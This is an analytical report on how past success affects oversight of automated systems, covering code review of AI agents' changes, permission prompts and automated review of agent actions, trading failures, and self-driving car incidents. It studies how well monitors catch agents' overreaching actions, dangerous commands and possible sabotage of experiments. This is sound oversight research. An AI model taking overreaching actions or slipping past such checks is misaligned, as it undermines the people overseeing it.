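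They checked several other explanations. One was that approval might have risen over the year regardless of experience, so they estimated how each person's approvals varied with both the date and the number of reviews completed. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for 46%. But each person's review count also rises over time, and half of the reviewers had no more than about 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate.

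Agents probably did not begin submitting smaller changes, since the median size stayed about the same. The changes could still have become simpler or better without becoming shorter.

Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of changes written by people in the same projects, to check whether reviewers had become more lenient about all code. The approval rate for these changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. This is good evidence that reviewers had not become more lenient in general, but it is no evidence against the possibility that agents' code improved, which would also raise approval of their changes alone. Developers may also have given agents their easier tasks, leaving people with changes that were harder to approve.

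Finally, Yu and colleagues checked whether a single agent had improved. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by 9 to 10 percentage points each for GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex. They suggest that the reviewers had changed, rather than any one agent. But developers updated all three agents during 2025, so the agents could have improved together. Across all reviewers, only Copilot's rise was clearly different from zero.

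Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, so these checks don't show whether the code got better. They still favour habituation as the explanation, because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely.

This argument is weak for two reasons. First, reviewers comment less when they find fewer faults. If a reviewer wrote one comment per fault and faults fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per change, comments would fall by 22% without any loss of scrutiny. Second, a sensible reviewer would inspect more reliable code less closely. The results fit improving agents about as well as they fit habituation.

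### Too much code for the reviewers

Yu and colleagues counted comments only on agents' changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared changes with and without detectable AI use in prominent open-source AI projects. By the second quarter of 2026, reviewers were writing 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 54% fewer on changes with no detected AI use, than they had written on all changes in early 2024.

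Over the same period, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. If the total number of review comments had stayed the same, comments per line would have fallen by about 65%. The two figures cover somewhat different groups of people, but a shortage of reviewers' time could plausibly explain most of the decline. Some of the code without detected AI use was probably AI-assisted too, because Bodkin and colleagues could identify AI use only where it had left traces.

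A company's internal records show a similar shortage. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged into its code within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Total changes roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half.

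The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. Management had set the target in advance, so early successes alone did not cause this shift.

Reviewers at the firm do not seem to have trusted AI code more than other code. After the target was set, changes labelled as AI-written were about as likely to receive a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. This is evidence against the idea that people had stopped paying attention to AI code in particular.

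He and colleagues also have evidence on outcomes. When a change causes trouble, developers often "revert" it by submitting another change that undoes it. The share of changes that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly as output doubled. They estimate that, at April 2026 usage levels, AI adoption had increased each developer's total changes 1.8-fold and reverts 1.4-fold. By this measure, total trouble increased but trouble per change fell.

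However, reverts reflect only the problems that somebody notices. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 20 defects, and developers find and revert 10. Later, 2,000 changes contain 60 defects, but developers know the code less well and revert only 20. The revert rate is 1% both times, but the number of hidden defects rises from 10 to 40. He and colleagues also found no unusual increase in bug fixes within two weeks of an AI-written change, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that neither measure captures all defects, serious incidents or code that becomes harder to maintain.

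### Permission prompts in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both since published data on how people respond when an agent asks for permission. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users were approving 93% of Claude Code's requests around the time Anthropic launched auto mode, its automated check. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3% of requests.

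Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many people approve by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another design, while a request to run a routine command gives them little to disagree with.

An approval rate is weak evidence about vigilance unless we know how many requests were dangerous. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send its requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approves about 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. Yet it stopped 90% of the overreaching actions in a set of artificial test cases. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is much better evidence of poor human vigilance, because the researchers knew which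 command was dangerous.

Many users have also reduced the number of permission requests they see. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have bypassed them at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. At OpenAI, a sizeable minority of staff let agents run any command beginning with "python" without asking, which allows an agent to do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues attribute such workarounds to frustration with constant requests. Neither company says whether people loosened their settings after a run of successes, so annoyance may explain these choices as much as trust does.

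With automated review, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside a restricted environment and need no approval. A second agent reviews the other 720 and rejects seven. Codex then finds a safer alternative in four of those cases and asks the user in three.

Such a large reduction in human review does not necessarily increase harm. In Anthropic's experiment, people missed about 86% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check missed 11%. An agent would have to issue nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to get past the automated check. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, a far smaller increase. But this comparison assumes that the test results carry over to real work and that users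 do not respond by giving the agent access to more valuable systems. Willison agrees that automated review is better than constant approval requests but stresses that 11% of dangerous commands still get through.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are the only usage figures here that measure harm directly, but they cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flag sessions in each mode. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would occur in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups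 may have been doing different work.

Running more agents can leave people with less time to supervise each one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 days for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. Even if researchers did nothing but supervise, they could spend only about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, which supports giving them more to do. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so many of these successes depended on supervision.

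New usage data will be a weaker measure of users' trust. Auto mode is already the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, and Anthropic announced in October that it would make it the default in most of its other Claude apps. A user who lets the agent run without approving each action may just have kept the default.

### Data that would separate habituation from justified trust

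A company could settle much of the question by having independent experts inspect a random sample of agents' changes from an early period and a later one. They would count the faults in the changes as submitted and the faults that remained after review. If reviewers had been checking less in the meantime, the results would point to different explanations:

| Faults in submitted changes | Faults remaining after review | Most likely explanation |
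|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Fewer | The agent improved enough to justify at least some of the reduction in checking |
| Fewer | More | Weaker checking more than cancelled the improvement |
| No change | No change | Reviewers dropped checks that were catching little |
| No change | More | Habituation or overload |

To detect a rise from 2% to 3% in the share of approved changes that still contain faults, the experts would need to inspect about 3,800 changes from each period. That is a lot of work, but the projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied merged at least 54,000 changes every quarter.

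To tell whether reviewers check less because of habituation or overload, a study would need to compare reviewers who have seen the same number of successes but have different workloads. If habituation is the cause, checking should decline even among reviewers with plenty of time.

Companies could also plant harmless test faults in ordinary work and record who catches them. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal for testing whether an AI company's oversight would catch an agent trying to sabotage experiments. Planted faults would show whether people still catch errors after a long run of successes, and whether they have learned which kinds of work need the most checking. Someone whose trust is justified might check less overall but should still catch most faults in the kinds of work where the agent often fails, while someone who approves out of habit would miss them there too.

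The same companies know which model handled each task, so they could compare people's behaviour while using one version with their behaviour after switching to another. People who respond to a model's actual reliability should check more when they switch to a weaker one, at least once they have seen its work. If they keep approving as before, their trust is probably based on the earlier model's record.

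Even 3,800 changes would probably not contain the rarest faults, so companies would also have to track serious incidents across the whole deployment.

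## Failures in automated trading

Trading firms relied on models and computers long before companies used AI agents, and they can measure the losses from their failures in dollars. As with AI agents, the best-known cases are disasters, but a study of banking crises also includes calm periods that were not followed by a crisis.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and wealthy people. It looked for pairs of related assets whose prices had drifted apart, then bought the cheaper asset and bet against the more expensive one. The gaps were usually small, so it borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile.

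LTCM started in 1994. It earned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and just under 20% in 1997, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by US regulators in the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. At the end of 1997, LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to its investors. This cut its capital from about $7.5 billion to $4.8 billion, but the fund apparently kept its positions as large as before.

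The payout therefore increased LTCM's leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own capital, by more than half. Assuming assets of $125 billion, the figure for the following August, leverage would have risen from about 17 to 26. The loss on those assets needed to wipe out the fund would have fallen from about 6% to less than 4%.

In August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world rushed into the safest assets, and the price gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow grew wider. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, leaving it with $2.3 billion of capital and leverage of about 54 to 1. In September, 14 of the firms that had lent to it or traded with it put in $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund.

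LTCM's record weakened outside supervision. The President's Working Group found that banks and investors had accepted very little information about the fund's risks, partly because of its "impressive track record", its partners' reputations and the hope of profiting from the relationship. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, likewise blames weak risk management at banks and brokers for letting the fund become too large and too indebted.

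It is less clear why the managers increased leverage. If their positions earned $1.2 billion a year, the return would be 16% on $7.5 billion of capital but 25% on $4.8 billion. Managers whose fund's returns have just halved therefore have a reason to shrink its capital even if they don't think the risk has fallen. But LTCM's managers seem to have thought the risk was low, since the firm maintained that its fund was about as risky as an investment in the S&P 500 share index without any borrowing. Four good years were weak evidence for this, because a fund with a one-in-ten chance of ruin each year would survive four years about 66% of the time.

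LTCM fits the claim that success leads to riskier deployment, but it was only partly automated, since managers decided how much risk to take after models estimated the risks. People still cite it because regulators clearly documented how a good record reduced scrutiny and what happened afterward.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to trade shares suffered losses far outside the range they considered normal. According to press reports the following week, some of the most consistently profitable funds of this type had lost 5 to 30% so far that month.

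Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' own records. They instead simulated a simple strategy that each day buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. In 1998 it would have earned an average of 0.57% a day. By 2007, after a great deal of money had flowed into similar strategies, it earned only 0.13%. A fund would have needed leverage of about 9 to 1 to earn what it had earned in 1998 with leverage of 2 to 1. (Leverage here is the total of purchases and bets against shares, divided by the fund's capital.)

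The table shows the simulated returns at 8-to-1 leverage, which Khandani and Lo considered realistic, and at the 1998 level.

| | Leverage of 2 to 1 | Leverage of 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.8% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Total for the three days | −6.7% | −25.1% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.9% | +23.7% |

A fund that kept its positions all week would have recovered most of its losses. But many funds had cut their positions by Thursday, as a precaution or because their lenders required it, so they missed part of Friday's rebound.

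Khandani and Lo thought the most likely explanation was that one or more large portfolios had to be sold quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Those sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and some of these funds then sold too. They called this hypothesis tentative. In a follow-up, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) found signs that the trouble had begun in July and lasted until the end of the year.

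This case fits the claim poorly. If the simulation is a good guide, funds borrowed more because competition had reduced their returns, not because success had convinced them the risk was lower. Success still contributed by attracting competitors and leading investors to expect high returns. Share prices had also become less volatile, which may have made extra borrowing seem safer, but the simulation can't show how much this mattered.

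### When many firms use the same method

Twenty years earlier, the share market had fallen sharply when many investors using portfolio insurance needed to sell at once. These investors limited their losses by selling stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the share market, as the market fell. This could work well for a single pension fund, but by October 1987 investors were using it to protect tens of billions of dollars of shares. On 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall.

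Suppose portfolio insurance is rare, and each 1% fall in the market makes its users sell enough to lower prices by another 0.1%. An initial fall of 1% then grows to about 1.1%. If six times as many investors use the method, each 1% fall causes a further 0.6%, and the total decline reaches 2.5%. With ten times as many users, every fall causes another just as large, and the decline continues until other investors buy.

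Early success could help portfolio insurance spread, and wider use would make it more dangerous. A good early record would therefore be a poor guide to how it would perform once it was popular, even if nobody became careless. It is disputed how much this explains the 1987 crash, because share prices also fell steeply in countries where few investors used portfolio insurance.

Automated selling also played a part in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then rebounded (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*). Staff from two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated jointly and published their findings that September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010).

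They found that a mutual fund company had used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Volume was a poor guide to how many contracts the market could absorb. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, then double the volume by trading contracts back and forth, the program sells 1,800 in the following minute, even though no new investors have arrived to buy them.

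The same company had made a sale of this size before. That time it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold the same number in about 20 minutes. The investigators did not say why the company had changed its method, and one earlier sale is not much of a track record, so the case is weak evidence that success led the company to relax its controls.

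The exchange where this program ran disputed the investigators' emphasis on it, arguing that its orders were a small part of total trading. Economists who later studied the transaction records found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell, which suggests that they did not start the crash. US prosecutors also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, who pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing orders he intended to cancel. The Flash Crash is better evidence that automated systems can amplify one another's effects than that earlier success made anyone overconfident.

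### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software update. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened:

1. Knight's order-routing software once had a function called Power Peg, which broke a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed that the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
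2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. If anyone switched the function back on, it would no longer know when to stop.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to update one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
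4. On 1 August the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.

In about 45 minutes, the software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

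Knight had installed the update on a few servers at a time, but the exchange's programme did not begin until all of them had supposedly been updated. Knight therefore could not learn from the earlier installations what would happen when the relevant orders arrived.

Past success is a weak explanation for this failure. The SEC does not report that Knight gave the software more freedom because it had performed well. Knight may have assumed the old code was harmless because it had sat unused for nine years without causing trouble, but the SEC does not report that either.

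Knight had also had warnings. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its systems traded on leftover test data. It fixed that problem but did not review its controls more broadly. On the morning of the failure, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but they did not act on them. The SEC concluded that a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the failure. Weak control over software changes explains the loss much better than overconfidence after a good record.

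### Long calm periods and banking crises

LTCM is the only one of these cases that clearly fits the claim. The economist Hyman Minsky argued more generally that long periods of stability make financial systems fragile.

Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, divides borrowers into three types. Suppose three firms each have to pay $100,000 in interest this year and repay $200,000 of debt:

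| Minsky's term | Income this year | What the firm can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | $300,000 | Both the interest and the repayment |
| Speculative | $150,000 | The interest, but it must borrow again to make the repayment |
| Ponzi | $50,000 | Not even the interest, so it must borrow more or sell assets |

In Minsky's account, a long period of prosperity shifts an economy from mostly hedge borrowers (the term is unrelated to hedge funds) towards speculative and Ponzi ones. The economy then becomes unstable without an outside shock.

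A speculative borrower can have a perfect payment record as long as lenders keep refinancing its debt. Minsky also argues that new investment generates the profits that firms use to repay earlier loans. Lending can therefore help create the good record that seems to justify more lending, and borrowers' weaknesses may become visible only when lending slows. He supports the argument with theory and historical examples but does not test it statistically.

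Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested whether calm markets come before banking crises. They collected share prices from 60 countries, some going back to 1800, and a list of 259 crises. For each country and year, they compared share-price volatility with that country's trend, calculated from earlier data only. Because they included every year with suitable data, calm periods that were not followed by a crisis counted as evidence against the hypothesis.

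Several years of unusually low volatility predicted crises, though the level of volatility did not. The effect was largest when volatility was averaged over five years. For each 1% that volatility was below its trend, the probability of a crisis in the following year was about 1% higher. This increase appears to be in percentage points. If so, the effect is substantial, because a typical rich country has had a banking crisis about once every 37 years, a probability of roughly 2.7% a year.

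In newer data from fewer countries, lending and the leverage of financial firms also tended to rise above trend after long calm periods. We would expect this if calm encourages people to take risks.

However, good early results could lead to greater risk even if nobody becomes overconfident. Many financial firms limit their positions with formulas based on measured volatility. Suppose a bank sets its position so that an ordinary bad day costs $10 million. If prices typically move by 2% a day, it can hold $500 million of shares. If the typical move falls to 1%, it can hold $1 billion. When volatility returns to 2%, a bad day costs $20 million and the bank has to sell half of its shares, probably while other banks with similar formulas are selling too. A company that automatically gave an AI agent more autonomy as the agent's measured failure rate fell could have a similar problem.

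Danielsson and colleagues found no effect before the First World War, when share markets mattered less to most economies. They also found none when they used a different list of crises, which covered 24 countries from 1967 to 2006. But they found no effect for those countries and years with their original list either, so that sample may have been too small.

Cheap credit could both calm markets and encourage lending, in which case low volatility would not be the cause of the crises. The main result held after controlling for interest rates and the amount of credit in the economy, which makes this less likely, though other common causes are possible. The study defines "excessive" lending as lending above trend, but does not compare the cost of crises with the benefits of extra lending in the years before. It is therefore good evidence that calm periods tend to precede greater risk, but not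 that the people who took that risk were wrong to do so. It also concerns whole banking systems, so it applies to automated systems only by analogy.

### Trading controls

In November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, the SEC adopted its market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). The rule requires brokers that connect directly to exchanges to have controls that block apparently mistaken orders and orders that would exceed preset limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify each year that they comply.

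The rule was already in force when Knight failed. The unintended trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff could see the positions growing, but the monitoring tool did not send alerts or even display the limits.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement case under the rule (SEC, 2013). This was less than 3% of what the failure had cost Knight, so the penalty itself probably gave brokers little extra reason to prevent such errors. The rule's overall effect is hard to measure because outsiders rarely hear about orders that a control has blocked.

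Other controls apply to whole markets. After the 1987 crash, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which pause all share trading after a large fall. Under the current rules, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. After the Flash Crash, regulators added price bands, which prevent a share from trading too far from its recent average price. All these limits apply however well a trading program has performed.

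Some evidence suggests that trading pauses work. During the Flash Crash, an automatic control stopped futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. They might have recovered anyway, but the timing suggests that even a very short break can help when computers are reacting to one another. In March 2020, circuit breakers halted the whole US share market on four days, but nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without them.

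Controls can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered nearly 1,300 trading halts in US shares and funds. With so many shares halted, traders found it harder to value the funds that held them.

In January 2016, China introduced market-wide circuit breakers that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The breakers closed the market on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended them. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. The two thresholds were so close together that after the first pause, a further fall of only about two percentage points was enough to close the market.

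## Incidents and safety records of self-driving cars

US regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated cars, whereas trading firms seldom publish how often their programs go wrong. California also issues permits that state where and when a company's cars may drive without a human driver. These reports and permits help show how each company expanded its use of automated cars and whether its later failures were related to that expansion.

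| Programme | Record beforehand | What the company widened | What failed | Did the failure lie in the widened part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Poor | One operator in each test car instead of two | The software misjudged a pedestrian while the operator looked at her phone | Partly |
| Tesla Autopilot | Disputed | Sales to about 2 million owners, for use on almost any road | Drivers did not watch the road | Partly |
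| Cruise, 2023 | Short, with few serious crashes | Paid rides across San Francisco at all hours | A car dragged a pedestrian it had just hit | Probably not |
| Waymo, freeways | Very good, mostly on surface streets | Public rides on freeways | Cars entered closed lanes | Yes |
| Waymo, school buses | Very good | No new domain, but new software across the fleet | Cars passed stopped school buses | No, the first fault came from the update |

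### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier path, so it could not predict where she was going. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but did nothing for one second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent hard braking at false alarms.

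Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

That left the operator as the last safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. She had covered the same route in automated mode 73 times. Until about five months before the crash, Uber had a second employee sit beside the operator. The NTSB found that Uber had removed this safeguard without replacing it, and that supervisors rarely checked the video of operators at work. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's failure to deal with automation complacency among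 the contributing factors.

Reduced supervision therefore contributed to the death, but a good record does not explain why Uber reduced it. Days after the crash, the New York Times reported from internal documents that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was reporting about 5,600 miles between interventions in California. Companies count interventions differently, but hardly by enough to explain that gap. Uber said the second employee had mainly logged data, which could be done later. Cost and pressure to catch up seem more likely motives than confidence in the cars. When Uber resumed testing on public roads that December, it put two employees in each car again.

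### Tesla

Tesla expanded the use of Autopilot, its partial automation system, by selling cars equipped with it. About 2 million of these cars were in the United States by the end of 2023.

An early figure that made Tesla's Autopilot look safe was based on data that could not support it. In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, reported that Teslas' crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after the company added Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. Quality Control Systems, a consulting firm, obtained the data and reported two years later that most of the mileage records were incomplete. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59%. Those cars may not have been typical, so the real effect is unknown.

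NHTSA reached a much less favourable conclusion in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit something that an attentive driver should have had time to avoid. NHTSA found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes with enough detail to judge. It linked 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse by drivers and concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely they could use it.

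These findings fit the month-long driving trials, in which drivers' attention declined. But NHTSA did not follow individual drivers over time, so it could not tell whether they had become complacent or had been inattentive from the start. It also did not establish whether Teslas crashed more often per mile with Autopilot than without it.

Tesla recalled 2 million cars in December 2023 to add more prominent warnings and suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignore them. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a review of whether this was enough. Updated cars were still crashing, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could later reverse it.

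Tesla also removed human monitors from some of its robotaxis. It launched the service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In December it began testing cars with nobody inside, and in January 2026 it started carrying passengers in some cars without an employee on board.

Tesla had only a short record when it took that step. By mid-January it had reported 14 crashes, over what the news site Electrek estimated at about 800,000 miles. Many were minor, and Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes, so outsiders could not judge who was at fault. Cars also had a monitor on board for nearly all of those miles, and the count excludes any crashes the monitors prevented. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said months earlier that Tesla would remove the monitors by the end of 2025. Because the company set that deadline in advance, the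 decision is hard to attribute to its record, though Tesla might have postponed the removal if the results had been much worse.

### Cruise and California's permit ladder

California requires self-driving car companies to get permits in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first allows testing with a human at the wheel, then testing without one, and then deployment. A company may not deploy cars on public roads until the DMV has approved its application. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The permits specify an operating domain, which can limit streets, hours, speeds and weather.

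Regulators can require only modest evidence compared with what a company hopes to show. A 2025 draft of the California DMV rules refers to 50,000 miles of driverless testing within the intended operating domain. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure would show only that failures happen less than once every 17,000 miles or so. In April 2026 the state adopted rules with stricter safety criteria and broader data reporting, according to Sierra Daily News.

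Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, quickly won permission to expand its service. In June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission let it charge for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco, at up to 30 miles per hour. On 10 August 2023, the commission voted 3 to 1 to let both Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

Cruise had reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. But the city's fire chief opposed the expansion because her department had recorded robotaxis interfering with its work 55 times that year. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet. Cruise complied, so when its most serious crash happened, it had fewer cars on the road than in early August.

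On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise commissioned two investigations. The engineering firm Exponent found that the car dragged the pedestrian because its software misread the collision and lost track of her, although her legs were still in a camera's view. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without checking. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators, some of whom had not learned about the dragging from the company's first accounts. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement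 and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

Neither firm blamed Cruise's growth, but they were not asked to judge whether the company had expanded too fast. The available facts suggest that growth did not create the fault. The August vote concerned paid rides, but the car had no passengers, and Cruise had already been running driverless cars in much of the city. Still, more driving would have increased the chance of such an unusual sequence of events.

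Cruise could easily have kept a good safety record despite the fault. In its recall filing, the company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The chance of seeing no such collision in the roughly 5 million driverless miles it had driven would have been about 61% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower one.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted driverless service everywhere, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

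### Waymo's safety record

Waymo is a much better test of the claim because it has the best record and the widest expansion. By June 2026, its cars had driven about 270 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

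Waymo compiles these comparisons itself, but other evidence supports them. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied liability claims over 25 million driverless miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. IIHS also finds that Waymo's cars crash less often than cars driven by people. Even 270 million miles are too few to compare deaths precisely.

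Waymo's safety record does not seem to have worsened as the company grew. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* gives an earlier company figure of a 13-fold reduction (about 92%) in serious-injury crashes over more than 170 million miles. That figure and the more recent one are both cumulative, so the more recent miles must have been at least as safe as the earlier ones, unless the benchmarks changed. Meanwhile, the number of cars covered by Waymo's recall filings rose from 3,067 in late 2025 to 4,488 a year later.

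However, the human benchmarks cover only surface streets, so they can't show whether Waymo's cars were ready for the freeway rides it opened to the public in November 2025.

### Waymo on freeways

Waymo had driven on California freeways for years before offering public rides on them, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Its cars could now travel at the speed limit, often 65 miles per hour, and eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* describes close coordination with the highway police in California and Arizona.

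On 21 November 2025, the DMV expanded Waymo's permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to carry passengers there, which it received in August 2026, as Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*.

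By then the company had already restricted its freeway service twice. Its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, six times in all. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.
2. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the zone or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
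3. On 8 June the company's safety board decided to recall 3,871 cars. The new software recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it might be in one. Remote staff could also give more help.
4. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

The fix did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the later recall documents that Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Potter dates what appears to be the same incident to 5 November, before the update. If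 that were right, the incident would not be evidence of whether the update worked, but the recall documents are the better source.

That week a Waymo car also tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing freeway traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked it.

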